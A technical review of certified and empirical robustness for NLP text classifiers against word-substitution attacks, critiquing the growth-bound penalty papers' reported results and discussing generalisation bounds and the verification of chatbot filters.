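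SAFER (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces words with random synonyms instead of hiding them. Its guarantee depends on how much a word's synonym list overlaps with its substitute's. If every pair of lists shares 90% of its entries, changing $d$ words can affect at most $1-0.9^d$ of the copies, and two-class certificates again cover at most six changed words. If the two lists are identical, the substitution has no effect on the vote, so SAFER can certify many changes when the lists overlap closely enough.

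Text-CRS (2023) extends smoothing to reordering, insertion and deletion as well as synonym substitution. CERT-ED (2024) deletes random words and certifies robustness to a limited number of edits. None of these methods requires access to the network's internals, so they apply to an LSTM, a CNN or a large pretrained model.

### Choosing a method

The choice of method usually depends on which changes are allowed. If every word may change to a listed synonym, IBP is the practical starting point for a network that can be trained with it. For an existing network, linear relaxation is the better first attempt, followed by branch and bound on the sentences it narrowly fails to certify. Random masking suits attacks that replace a few words with any others.

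In the table, a time appears only where a paper gives it per input or for a stated number of inputs.

| Method | Set covered | Guarantee | LSTM | CNN | Effect of longer text | Time per input | Typical cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth bounds | boxes around words | deterministic | one cell; a sentence needs the recursion | yes | matrix bound adds up over all words; LSTM errors compound | | steepest slopes come from different inputs |
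| IBP | boxes, or a limited number of substitutions | deterministic | yes | yes | LSTM ranges can widen at every word | 0.005 s (CNN, film reviews) | lost cancellation, especially without IBP training |
| Linear relaxation | balls or boxes around words | deterministic | yes, with planes | yes | gate errors accumulate; the max-pooling bound weakens | 14 s (LSTM, 4 steps, 16 processors); 9.5 s (image CNN with pooling) | loose planes or pooling bounds |
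| Branch and bound | balls or boxes around words | deterministic | yes | yes | more neurons to split | | too many parts to check in time |
| ARC | limited string edits | deterministic | yes | no | merging errors pass through more cells | | one box merges many different strings |
| Random masking | any replacement of a few words | statistical, for the vote only | yes | yes | the certified number of words stays about the same, so their share falls | | narrow vote, or too many replaced words |

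## Training with sensitivity penalties and reading the published results

Ordinary training does nothing to keep a sensitivity bound small, so both growth-bound papers add their bounds to the training loss and then test how well the trained networks resist attacks.

### The two objectives

Let $\mathcal L_{ce}$ be the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Bouri and Saoud minimise

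$$
(1-\beta)\,\mathcal L_{ce}+\beta\sum_{i,j}M_{ij},
$$

and Bouri and colleagues minimise

$$
\mathcal L_{ce}+\beta\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}+\gamma\sum_{i,j,k}\mathcal T_{ijk}.
$$

The weight $\beta$ controls how strongly training suppresses slopes, and $\gamma$ does the same for curvature. Without the curvature term, the two objectives differ only in scale, and $\beta=0.1$ in the second corresponds to $\beta=0.091$ in the first.

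IBP training penalises the loss that substitutes from a synonym list could cause on a particular sentence. The growth-bound penalties use no such list, which is convenient when nobody knows which synonyms an attacker will use. But without a list, they suppress useful sensitivity, such as sensitivity to the difference between "good" and "bad", along with the harmful kind.

For a CNN, the entries of $M$ are absolute filter weights, so the first-order penalty is close to L1 regularisation, a standard penalty on the sum of absolute weights. Neither paper includes the obvious control, the same CNN with an L1 penalty tuned with equal care, so it is unclear how much of the CNN's improvement depends on the growth-bound formula.

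The penalty shrinks the matrix. Besides the BiLSTM's fall from 96.50 to 45.33, Bouri and Saoud report that the sum of the entries on IMDB fell from 10,475 to 4,010 for the CNN and from 7,375 to 4,219 for S4. But a certificate compares the bound with the margin, and a penalty on sensitivity can also shrink the margins, which the papers do not report.

The CNN's sum also suggests that the program differs from the printed formula. The full matrix for a 512-word review has about 59 million entries, which would make the average entry 0.0002. Counting each of the 460,800 filter weights once gives a more plausible average of 0.023. Even the reduced sum of 4,010 is about 5,800 times the cross-entropy of a two-class network that guesses, which is 0.69. If the program used the sum unscaled, a $\beta$ of 0.1 would make the penalty much larger than the classification loss. Anyone repeating the work would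 therefore need the scaling from the code, since the printed value of $\beta$ may mean little without it.

### The reported accuracies

Both papers use IMDB, with 25,000 film reviews each for training and testing, and Yahoo! Answers, with 1.4 million training questions and 50,000 test questions across ten topics. Both evaluate three attacks on 1,000 test texts per dataset. PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) replaces words greedily, guided by how much each word matters to the prediction and how far a replacement lowers the predicted probability. GA is a genetic attack like the one Jia and colleagues used. PSO (particle swarm optimisation) moves a group of altered texts towards the most damaging ones found so far.

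The table also includes fast triplet metric learning (FTML), a defence that both growth-bound papers leave out. In *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Wang and He (2022) train the word vectors to pull each word towards its synonyms and push it away from randomly chosen words. All figures are percentages as printed.

| Data | Training | Unaltered, CNN | Unaltered, BiLSTM | PWWS, CNN | PWWS, BiLSTM | GA, CNN | GA, BiLSTM | PSO, CNN | PSO, BiLSTM |
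|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | ordinary | 89.7 | 89.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| IMDB | IBP | 81.7 | 77.6 | 75.9 | 67.5 | 76.0 | 67.8 | 75.9 | 67.6 |
| IMDB | FTML | 88.1 | 87.2 | 81.1 | 79.0 | 81.4 | 79.2 | 81.1 | 78.8 |
| IMDB | GBM | 90.2 | 89.6 | 76.3 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 77.8 | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| IMDB | S-GBT | 79.4 | 88.4 | 80.3 | 86.1 | 83.0 | 85.6 | 92.3 | 92.4 |
| Yahoo | ordinary | 72.6 | 74.7 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
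| Yahoo | IBP | 63.1 | 54.3 | 54.9 | 47.3 | 54.9 | 47.6 | 54.8 | 47.0 |
| Yahoo | FTML | 69.4 | 71.4 | 65.1 | 67.8 | 65.1 | 67.8 | 65.0 | 67.8 |
| Yahoo | GBM | 72.8 | 73.0 | 66.2 | 67.0 | 66.1 | 67.0 | 67.3 | 68.6 |
| Yahoo | S-GBT | 63.3 | 66.4 | 88.6 | 88.0 | 89.0 | 87.5 | 90.7 | 89.8 |

GBM keeps accuracy on unaltered text close to that of ordinary training. Adding the curvature penalty lowers the CNN's accuracy by 10.8 points on IMDB and 9.5 on Yahoo, and the BiLSTM's by 1.2 and 6.6. Bouri and colleagues still describe accuracy on unaltered text as competitive.

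Two of the gains printed in the S-GBT paper do not match its main table. In the table, S-GBT's CNN beats GBM's under PWWS by 4.0 points on IMDB and 22.4 on Yahoo, but the printed gains are 5.7 and 15.8. Both printed gains would be correct if S-GBT had scored 82.0% on both datasets. The paper's study of the penalty weights gives 82.0% as the best PWWS result for the BiLSTM on IMDB. It gives 86.1% for the CNN, whereas the main table gives 86.1% for the BiLSTM and 80.3% for the CNN. The text may have swapped the two networks, but the paper alone does not show which numbers are right.

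In the study, accuracy under PWWS was highest at $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.3$. If these weights were chosen using the same test reviews as the main table, the main results are somewhat inflated. Choosing the weights on separate validation reviews would avoid this problem.

### Attack results under the name of certified accuracy

Bouri and Saoud write in their introduction that GBM reaches 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB and surpasses IBP by about 16.7%. Both numbers come from the BiLSTM's results under PSO, where IBP has 67.6%. The corresponding claim by Bouri and colleagues, 90.7% on Yahoo and a gain of 23.4%, comes from the CNN's results under PSO. These accuracies are the share of texts on which one attack failed, not the share proven robust.

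Bouri and Saoud report no certified accuracy in their paper or its appendices. They define two measures for their experiments, accuracy on unaltered text and accuracy under attack, and neither requires a certificate.

The missing certified accuracy for the CNN could be computed with little extra work, since the code for GBM is public and the window-wise bound can be combined with the margin condition. The result might be low, because a penalty can make a network hard to attack without making the bound tight enough to prove robustness. A BiLSTM would first need the recursion over all its cells.

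The attack results do not even give an upper limit on what such a certificate could prove. Both papers define the substitution set through neighbours in GloVe space, but PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, GA from counter-fitted vectors, and PSO from HowNet, a database that describes each word by basic units of meaning. An attack may miss a GloVe neighbour that would change the prediction because its source doesn't list that word. It may also succeed with a word outside the set, which would not contradict a certificate for that set.

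The stated set is itself doubtful. Like Jia and colleagues, Yang and colleagues measure the distance of 0.5 in counter-fitted vectors. They also report that the average distance between words in their GloVe vectors is 8.54, so a radius of 0.5 in those vectors would probably leave most words with few or no neighbours.

### Two denominators

In the Yahoo results, S-GBT's CNN correctly classifies 63.3% of unaltered questions and 90.7% of attacked ones. An attack can't raise accuracy on the same questions, so the two percentages must have different denominators. The 63.3% covers the whole test set, and the 90.7% covers only questions that the network classified correctly before the attack. Under attack, the network therefore classifies an estimated $0.633\times0.907=57.4\%$ of all questions correctly.

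The denominator is less certain for GBM. Bouri and Saoud say only that they sample 1,000 test texts at random, which suggests that the sample includes misclassified ones. Bouri and colleagues copy the GBM results into their own table under the narrower definition. GBM's 67.3% under PSO could therefore be a share of all questions, or a share of the 72.8% that it classifies correctly, in which case it would be 49.0% of all questions.

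| Data and network, under PSO | S-GBT, share of all inputs | GBM, if its figure counts all inputs | GBM, if it counts only inputs classified correctly before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 73.3 | 84.3 | 76.0 |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 81.7 | 84.3 | 75.5 |
| Yahoo, CNN | 57.4 | 67.3 | 49.0 |
| Yahoo, BiLSTM | 59.6 | 68.6 | 50.1 |

The headline gain of 23.4 points thus becomes either a loss of 9.9 or a gain of 8.4, depending on which inputs GBM's figures count. If they count every input, S-GBT does worse than GBM in all twelve comparisons across the three attacks. If they count only correctly classified inputs, S-GBT does better in nine comparisons and worse in the three for the CNN on IMDB.

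The first reading fits the text of the GBM paper better, and on that reading the curvature penalty did not help. GBM's CNN would keep 92.4% of its correct Yahoo answers under PSO, slightly more than S-GBT's 90.7%, which supports the same conclusion. A recount of the original attack results would show which reading is correct.

The older defences provide a second check, because their figures almost certainly cover all inputs. IBP's 75.9% for the IMDB CNN is close to the 75.0% that Jia and colleagues measured over all reviews for a similar network. If the 75.9% covered only correctly classified reviews, it would equal 62% of all reviews, well below the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues certified. Over all inputs, S-GBT beats the best pre-GBM defence in the growth-bound tables in only two of twelve comparisons, both for the BiLSTM on IMDB. On the Yahoo CNN under PSO, for example, S-GBT's 57.4% is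 below the 62.5% of ATFL, a method that trains on attacked texts.

### Results carried over from earlier papers

In both growth-bound papers, the results for ordinary training, IBP and three other older defences match those of Yang and colleagues to the last decimal. The authors evidently took these numbers from earlier work and ran the attacks only on their own networks. Any difference in attack software, search effort or synonym lists therefore appears as a difference between defences.

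The PSO results suggest that such a difference exists. For every defence with carried-over results, accuracy is at most 1.8 points higher under PSO than under PWWS. For GBM on IMDB, the gap is 8.0 points with the CNN and 7.5 with the BiLSTM, so PSO was a much weaker attack there. Bouri and colleagues credit their strong PSO results to the curvature penalty, which limits interactions between replaced words, but GBM shows the same pattern without that penalty. A different version of PSO would explain both sets of results. Yang and colleagues take the attacker's replacement words from their counter-fitted synonym lists, while the growth-bound papers ran PSO with HowNet.

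Leaving out FTML also makes GBM look stronger. By the printed figures, FTML and GBM each win six of the twelve comparisons, with GBM winning all four under PSO. On IMDB under PWWS, FTML's CNN leads by 4.8 points.

FTML and GBM could work together, because the first-order bound multiplies sensitivities $M_{ij}$ by displacements $|\delta_j|$. FTML shrinks the displacements between synonyms, and GBM shrinks the sensitivities. Bouri and Saoud freeze the word vectors, so their training does not shrink the displacements.

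Small gains may also be due to chance. If two defences have the same true accuracy under attack, about 76%, and each is tested on 1,000 independently sampled texts, their measured accuracies will differ by up to about 4 points in 95% of cases. Six of GBM's twelve reported gains over the earlier defences in its table are smaller than that, including gains of 0.4 and 0.6 points for the IMDB CNN. The other six range from 4.7 to 8.8 points.

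### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

High accuracy under attack can mean that few harmful substitutions exist, or that the search cannot find them. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) distinguished between these explanations by dividing a trained film-review classifier's scores by a small number, called a temperature, before converting them to probabilities. This pushes the probability of the predicted class towards 100% but does not change which class is predicted.

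The altered classifier therefore makes the same predictions on every possible text. Yet its measured accuracy rose from 20.4% to 59.3% under PWWS, and from 17.8% to 54.4% under TextFooler, another synonym attack. Both attacks search for words whose replacement lowers the predicted probability, so they have little to guide them when that probability stays near 100% for almost every replacement.

Training can produce the same effect by accident. When Raina and colleagues rescaled the gradients during otherwise ordinary training, the network became almost 100% confident and scored 53.0% under PWWS. They found that simple recalibration removed most of the apparent robustness in such networks. Extremely unconfident networks can also mislead an attack, but the effect was smaller, and the score under PWWS rose from 20.4% to 25.2%.

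It is unknown whether this happens in the growth-bound networks, because neither paper reports the networks' confidence or an attack with rescaled scores. Bouri and Saoud explain their results by the difficulty attacks have in finding effective changes when sensitivity is low. But attacks would have this difficulty both with a robust network and with a non-robust one that gives the search a poor signal.

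This check matters most for the result on BERT, a large pretrained language model. On 500 IMDB reviews, Bouri and Saoud report 92.1% accuracy on unaltered text and 90.6% under TextFooler. An undefended BERT fell to 10.3%, and the smoothing method Text-CRS reached 84.4%. In their set-up, a frozen BERT supplies word vectors to a CNN or LSTM, and the growth-bound penalty applies only to that upper network. Replacing one word can change BERT's vectors for all the others, and the penalty does not limit those changes. A loss of only 1.5 points would be impressive, but the upper network's growth bound matrix cannot explain it alone.

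### What the penalties offer

The evidence supports GBM as an empirical defence that takes little compute. Even on the less favourable count, it correctly classifies 48% to 50% of all Yahoo questions under attack, compared with 5% to 12% for ordinary training, and 69% to 76% of all IMDB reviews, compared with 0% to 3%. Sampling error cannot explain differences this large, though the attacks may not be identical and weak search signals may account for part of the gap.

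On IMDB, GBM takes 25 seconds per training epoch for the BiLSTM, compared with 4 minutes 53 seconds for IBP. For the CNN, GBM takes 2 seconds and IBP takes 5. The BiLSTM comparison is uneven because GBM bounds only the last cell in each direction, while IBP carries ranges through the whole review. To support a sentence-level certificate, a growth-bound calculation would also have to cover every cell, and would lose much of its speed advantage.

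S4 benefits less from the GBM penalty than the CNN and BiLSTM do. With the penalty, its accuracy on IMDB is 49.4% under PWWS, 42.6% under PSO and 52.6% under TextFooler. On the two attacks used for all three models, S4 scores well below the CNN and BiLSTM trained with the same penalty. With ordinary training, S4 reaches 88.1% accuracy on unaltered reviews. Bouri and Saoud found no earlier S4 results to compare with.

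GBM is worth trying alongside FTML for users who want a classifier that is harder to fool but don't need a proof of robustness. The case for adding the curvature penalty is weak until someone repeats the comparison with a single denominator. IBP training is the better-supported choice for users who need a proof, because it has published certified accuracies and the growth-bound methods don't.

### A reporting protocol

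A study that follows these steps would avoid the ambiguities above:

1. Publish the substitution lists, and name the vector space and radius behind them. Use the same lists for every defence.
2. Report certified accuracy over all test inputs, with every rival class covered.
3. Attack each network using only substitutes from the certified set. If an attack changes the prediction on a certified text, the proof or the program contains an error. Attacks with WordNet or HowNet synonyms are still informative about other threats, but they need a separate column.
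4. Choose one random sample of texts before training, and attack every defence on it with the same software and search limits. Count a misclassified text as a failure without attacking it. Report certified accuracy on this sample as well as on the full test set.
5. Adapt the attack to the defence. The search should compare margins instead of probabilities, because changing the temperature multiplies every margin by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. The evaluator should also try gradient-guided replacements, repeated random starts, and successful attacks copied from an undefended network.
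6. Train every defence several times from different random starting weights and report the spread. In the tests of Raina and colleagues, the spread reached 5 points for one training method under TextFooler, which is more than half of GBM's largest printed gain.
7. Include controls that isolate the penalty: the same network without it, the same network with an ordinary weight penalty, and a version of S-GBT with $\gamma=0$. Tune all of them on validation texts with equal effort.

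When measured on the same sample with the same substitution set, certified accuracy can be no higher than accuracy under attack, which can be no higher than accuracy on the unaltered texts. Readers can check both inequalities in any results table. A tighter bound or a stronger search is worth trying on texts that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack but that have no certificate.

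## What sensitivity bounds say about accuracy on unseen text

Bouri and Saoud list better generalisation on clean text among the aims of their penalty. They use "generalisation" to mean accuracy on the unaltered test set, which they measure. In learning theory, the word refers to the gap between a classifier's error on its training texts and its error on new texts from the same source. A generalisation certificate is an upper bound on that gap that holds with a stated probability, usually computed from the training data and the weights alone.

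A small gap does not imply high accuracy. A classifier that labels every review positive is wrong about half the time on both training reviews and unseen reviews, so its gap is close to zero.

A test set gives a strong guarantee without any sensitivity bound. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to be from its expected value. It implies that, with 95% probability, the true error exceeds the error on $n$ test texts by at most $\sqrt{\ln 20/(2n)}$, which is 0.8 percentage points for 25,000 film reviews. The growth-bound CNN has a test error of 9.8%, so at this confidence level its error on new reviews is at most 10.6%, provided that the test reviews are independent draws and nobody used them to tune the network.

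The same inequality applies to certified accuracy. Jia and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 74.2% for their CNN on 1,000 reviews. If those reviews were a random sample, then with 95% probability the CNN is correct and certifiable on at least 70.3% of new reviews.

A bound computed from training data has to be judged against these figures. Its advantages are that it needs no held-out texts and might explain why a network generalises. Sensitivity can enter such a bound in two ways.

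### Regions in which the loss is stable

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, divide the space of labelled inputs into $K$ regions, which they fix before seeing the training data. A learning algorithm is $(K,\epsilon)$-robust if the loss on any training example differs by at most $\epsilon$ from the loss on every other point in the same region. For $n$ independent training examples and a loss between 0 and $L$, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

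$$
|\text{expected loss}-\text{training loss}| \;\le\; \epsilon+L\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} .
$$

New texts can have a different average loss from the training texts for two reasons. They may fall into the regions in different proportions, which the square-root term accounts for, and their losses may differ from those of training texts in the same region, which $\epsilon$ accounts for.

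Sensitivity bounds control only $\epsilon$. If we count errors, so that $L=1$, and a certificate holds throughout the region of every training text, then $\epsilon=0$. The bound then depends on the number of regions, and in high dimensions that number explodes. Suppose that we halve the range of each input coordinate and separate the two labels. With 25,000 training texts and 95% probability, the bound is as follows:

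| Coordinates | Regions | Limit on the gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 64 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 34 |
| 13 | 16,384 | 95 |
| 14 | 32,768 | 135 (empty) |
| 300 | $4\times10^{90}$ | $10^{45}$ (empty) |

A limit above 100 points is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%. The last row describes a text of one word. A 512-word review has 153,600 coordinates, and its number of regions has more than 46,000 digits. The regions in this example are also unrealistically wide, because a certificate would have to cover half the range of every coordinate at once.

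Using words instead of coordinates helps very little. Substitution sets overlap, so they cannot serve as regions directly. Suppose we could sort a vocabulary of 50,000 words into separate groups of nine mutual substitutes. One-word texts would then give about 11,100 regions and a limit of 78 points. The bound would already be vacuous for two-word texts. *Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* (2013) notes more generally that robustness bounds are usually loose because covering a space can take so many regions.

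Real texts occupy only a tiny part of the space, and Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, use this fact. If the training data occupy $T$ regions, their limit for error counts is

$$
\epsilon+(\sqrt2+1)\sqrt{\frac{T\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{2T\ln(2K/\delta)}{n} .
$$

The bound now depends on the total number of regions only through its logarithm. They also prove that if the regions' probabilities, ranked from largest to smallest, fall off exponentially, $T$ grows only as the logarithm of $n$.

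That is a large improvement, but the coordinate grid is still too fine for text. For one word vector, the new bound falls below 100 points only if all 25,000 training texts lie in at most 12 regions. For a 512-word review, the logarithm alone is about 106,000, so the bound is 1,350 points even if every training text lies in the same region, which is too large to be informative. A useful bound would need a far coarser partition that still groups texts only when the trained network has nearly the same loss on them.

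A verifier usually certifies only some of the training texts. Xu and Mannor cover this case with pseudo-robustness, a weaker condition that has to hold for only $\hat n$ of the $n$ training examples. This is the most direct link between per-text certificates and generalisation, but it can loosen the limit a lot. The limit rises by $(n-\hat n)/n$, so certifying 60% of the training texts adds 40 percentage points to it.

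Xu and Mannor also prove that "weak robustness" is necessary and sufficient for generalisation as the training set grows. Weak robustness requires the average loss on most possible test sets to be close to the average training loss, which has little to do with resistance to synonym substitutions. For example, the ordinarily trained film-review networks in the growth-bound tables do well on unseen text, even though an attack can overturn almost every correct prediction.

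### Margins divided by layer norms

The second kind of bound replaces regions with a measure of how complicated a function the weights can express. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every margin threshold $\gamma>0$ satisfies

$$
\text{error on new inputs} \;\le\; \text{share of training inputs with margin at most }\gamma \;+\; \tilde O\!\left(\frac{\|X\|_2\,R}{\gamma\,n}\ln W+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).
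$$

Here the margin compares the correct class with its strongest rival, $\|X\|_2$ is the root of the summed squares of all the training inputs, and $W$ is the largest layer width. The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. For activations with slope at most 1, the complexity $R$ is

$$
R=\Big(\prod_i\|A_i\|\Big)\Big(\sum_i\big(b_i/\|A_i\|\big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2},
$$

where $\|A_i\|$ is the norm of layer $i$ and $b_i$ adds up the Euclidean lengths of its neurons' weight vectors. (The full theorem can also measure each layer's distance from a fixed reference matrix.) The first factor is the familiar norm product.

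Dividing by the margin accounts for confidence, but a margin is only meaningful relative to the norms. Multiplying the final layer by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any prediction. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) shows that a bound with the margin but without the norms would be invalid for this reason. In the theorem above, $R$ also grows by a factor of ten, so the two changes cancel.

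Bartlett and colleagues use their theorem to compare networks and do not report any values of the bound. For the text CNN, a rough calculation shows that the bound is vacuous. The calculation treats the convolution as an ordinary matrix, as the theorem does, with one row for each of the 195,456 window outputs of a 512-word review. It assumes that all filters have the same norm, that all word vectors have the same norm, and that there are no biases. The complexity term is then at least 505, even for the largest margin that such a network could reach on any review. Rescaling the weights or the vectors does not change this number. The omitted constant would have to be smaller than 1/505 for the bound to be informative.

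Most of the excess comes from counting every filter about 500 times, although the network learns it only once. A bound that uses weight sharing could avoid this. Chen, Li and Zhao (2019), in *On Generalization Bounds of a Family of Recurrent Neural Networks*, derive one for a recurrent network whose steps are convolutions with $k$ filters of width $k$. It grows in proportion to $k$ and to the number of steps, and only logarithmically with the input dimension. However, the theorem does not cover the text CNN, which has no recurrent steps, and it also requires orthogonal filters and average pooling.

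### How the recurrent bounds depend on length

Chen and colleagues compare how their bound and an earlier one grow for a recurrent network without gates, with $t$ steps, $d^2$ weights and recurrent matrix $U$. The remaining factor in both bounds is $1/(\sqrt n\,\gamma)$, apart from logarithms and the norms of the other matrices.

| Norm of $U$ | Chen and colleagues | Earlier bound |
|---|---|---|
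| below 1 | $d$ | $dt^2$ |
| exactly 1 | $dt$ | $dt^2$ |
| above 1 | $\sqrt{d^3t}$ | $dt^2\,\|U\|^t$ |

The exponential growth disappears from the last row because tanh keeps every hidden coordinate between −1 and 1, however strongly the matrix stretches the state. The language model trained by Chen and colleagues has 128 hidden units, 56 steps and a recurrent norm of 2.68. With these values, the new bound is about 10,700 and the earlier one is about $4\times10^{29}$, before multiplying by the other norms and dividing by $\sqrt n\,\gamma$. Chen and colleagues do not convert either value into an error rate.

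For an LSTM, their complexity term has the form

$$
\frac{d\,\|V\|\,\lambda}{\sqrt n\,\gamma}\sqrt{\log\Big(\frac{\theta^t-1}{\theta-1}\,d\sqrt n\Big)},\qquad
\lambda=\min\Big\{\sqrt d,\ \|\Theta^{(g)}\|\,B\,\frac{\beta^t-1}{\beta-1}\Big\}.
$$

Here $d$ is the largest of the word, state and output dimensions, $V$ is the final layer, and $B$ is an upper bound on the length of a word vector. The rate $\beta=\bar f+\|U^{(g)}\|\,\bar I\,\bar o$ combines the largest gate values with the cell gate's recurrent weights, and $\theta$ adds the norms of the other three recurrent matrices to $\beta$. Small gate values therefore tighten the bound. If $\theta$ exceeds 1, the bound still grows roughly as $\sqrt t$.

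The norm of the hidden state is at most $\lambda$, so no margin can exceed $\sqrt2\,\|V\|\,\lambda$. Substituting this maximum gives the term's lowest possible value. On IMDB, with 300-dimensional word vectors and 25,000 reviews, that value is about 4.4, up to an unstated constant, so the bound is almost certainly vacuous. On the 1.4 million Yahoo questions it is 0.64, but reaching it would require every question to have the largest possible margin and $\theta$ to be close to zero. With $\theta=2$ and 256 words, it rises to 2.5, which makes the bound vacuous again.

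Other recurrent bounds differ mainly in which norms they use. *Generalization and Risk Bounds for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, because it is easier to penalise during training. Limiting the most that $U$ can stretch a vector gives a tighter bound, but both versions contain powers of the recurrent norm up to the $t$-th. *Interpretable Deep Recurrent Neural Networks via Unfolding Reweighted $\ell_1$-$\ell_1$ Minimization* (2020) obtains a bound that grows as $\sqrt t$ for its own recurrent design. *Length independent generalization bounds for deep SSM architectures via Rademacher contraction* (2024) removes the dependence on length for deep state space models, which include S4, by imposing stability constraints.

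The contraction that limits the effect of an early substitution thus also keeps the generalisation bound from growing with the length of the text. Chen and colleagues point out the same drawback as before, that the network can represent less.

### What a growth bound matrix would need

Neither growth-bound paper derives a generalisation bound of either kind, and the bounds described above are all older than the matrix.

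The window-wise bound and the margin condition already show how wide a region around a training text can be before the prediction might change. To compute the bound with regions, a researcher would fix a partition, count the training texts whose certificates cover their whole region, and apply the theorem for pseudo-robust algorithms. A curvature bound with the actual gradient could enlarge some of these certificates, but neither the matrix nor the tensor reduces the number of regions enough. If training made the network half as sensitive, each region could be twice as wide, and a grid of $4^{300}$ regions would shrink to $2^{300}$.

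A growth bound matrix limits how much the output changes when the words change and the weights stay fixed. For the margin bounds, Chen and colleagues instead limit how much the output changes when the *weights* change and the words stay fixed, because training could have produced any network in a large class and the bound has to hold for all of them at once. In a single layer $\sigma(Wx)$, the size of $W$ scales the effect of a change in the input, while the size of $x$ scales the effect of a change in the weights.

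For a CNN, the entries of $M$ are absolute filter weights, so limiting their sum also limits the filters' norms, and a norm-based bound follows. This bound would have the same problems as the calculation above. For an LSTM, a small matrix entry can come from a nearly closed gate instead of small weights, so the matrix does not limit the norms. The CNN tensor contains no information beyond $M$, and the LSTM tensor again describes changes in the words.

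Chen and colleagues give a deeper reason why such bounds are loose. The bounds hold for every data distribution, including those in which the labels are unrelated to the inputs. Real reviews are much easier to classify than that, but the bounds cannot account for this.

### Does lower sensitivity go with higher accuracy?

A bound can be too loose to usefully limit the error and still rank networks correctly. Bartlett and colleagues tested this by training AlexNet, an image classifier, on small photographs with either true or random labels. The excess risk (test error minus training error) closely tracked the product of the layer norms. The norms kept growing after the excess risk had levelled off, but dividing them by the margins removed this growth. Margins alone were uninformative because their distributions looked similar for true and random labels. After normalisation, it was clear that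 the random labels were the harder task.

These correlations cannot certify any one network. Bartlett and colleagues rescaled the norm products to make the two curves for random labels meet, so their plot does not show what error rate a given norm implies. The difficulty of the task may also affect both the norm and the error rate, because a network's output has to change more sharply with its input to memorise random labels. In that case, forcing the norms down need not improve accuracy. When Bartlett and colleagues added weight decay, the normalised margins did not visibly improve. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, notes that most earlier research tested Lipschitz penalties by experiment and left the underlying principles less explored.

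In the growth-bound papers, the GBM penalty cuts the sum of the matrix entries by more than half for the IMDB CNN and BiLSTM, yet accuracy on unaltered text barely changes. Bouri and Saoud base their claim of improved generalisation on gains of at most 0.5 points. For S4, ordinary training gives the highest accuracy on unaltered reviews. These few results suggest that the networks were more sensitive than they needed to be, but they do not show that reducing sensitivity improves accuracy on new text.

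The curvature penalty of Bouri and colleagues lowers accuracy on unaltered text by up to 10.8 points compared with GBM. This drop under a further penalty on sensitivity suggests that lower sensitivity does not always improve accuracy. Accuracy probably falls because the stronger penalty keeps the network from fitting even its training texts. The IBP-trained CNN of Jia and colleagues seems to have had this problem, since its accuracy was limited even on its training reviews and only 5 points lower on new ones.

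Neither growth-bound paper reports training accuracy, though one pass over the training set would be enough to measure it. If the S-GBT networks also do badly on their training texts, the penalty is too strong, and a smaller $\gamma$ in the training objective should recover some accuracy. If they fit those texts well, the lost accuracy comes from a wider gap between training and test performance, which would count against the idea that low curvature helps a text classifier generalise.

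## What a certified classifier does and does not establish about an NLP system

A certificate is about vectors, weights and scores, but a product's users type sentences. Applying the certificate to the product therefore requires checking which sentences the vectors represent, which edits the certificate leaves out, whether the running program matches the proof, and whether the proof covers the whole network.

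### Regions that contain few sentences

A substitution list may contain a word that changes a sentence's meaning, and it omits most ways of rephrasing the sentence. For example, "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" are effectively the same question, but no word-for-word substitution turns one into the other.

Both questions come from Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*. They also mention that replacing "good" with "best" can change the right answer when the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. When it does, a certificate covering that replacement proves that the classifier is wrong on at least one of the two versions.

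Casadio and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between regions of vectors and meanings of sentences, and measured it on two filters for chatbots. One filter recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical questions. A pretrained encoder turns the whole sentence into a vector, which a network with 30 inputs and 128 hidden units then classifies.

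They drew a region around each positive training sentence and tried to verify that the network gives every point in it the same label. They also generated 144,500 rewordings of the robot questions and 11,209 of the medical ones, and counted how many fell inside any region. The table gives percentages for ordinarily trained networks. Marabou is a more precise verification tool than ERAN, the other one used.

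| Questions | Region around each sentence | Verified by ERAN | Verified by Marabou | Rewordings inside a region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | cube, ±0.005 | 88.67 | | 1.95 |
| Robot | cube, ±0.05 | 0.00 | 1.79 | 38.47 |
| Robot | box around copies with word edits | 1.80 | 11.69 | 47.67 |
| Medical | cube, ±0.005 | 97.86 | | 0.09 |
| Medical | cube, ±0.05 | 5.00 | 37.96 | 28.49 |
| Medical | box around machine-made variants | 50.09 | 61.57 | 28.74 |

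Nearly all of the small cubes are verified, but they contain almost no rewordings. Those for the medical questions contain only 10 of the 11,209. In 30 dimensions, making a cube ten times wider multiplies its volume by $10^{30}$, and most of the proofs then fail.

For the medical questions, boxes fitted to edited copies of a sentence contain about as many rewordings as the wide cubes, but Marabou verifies 61.57% of the boxes, compared with 37.96% of the cubes. Casadio and colleagues then trained the network on the worst points they could find in these boxes. The strongest tool in their comparison, $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, verified 88.41% of the boxes for the resulting network.

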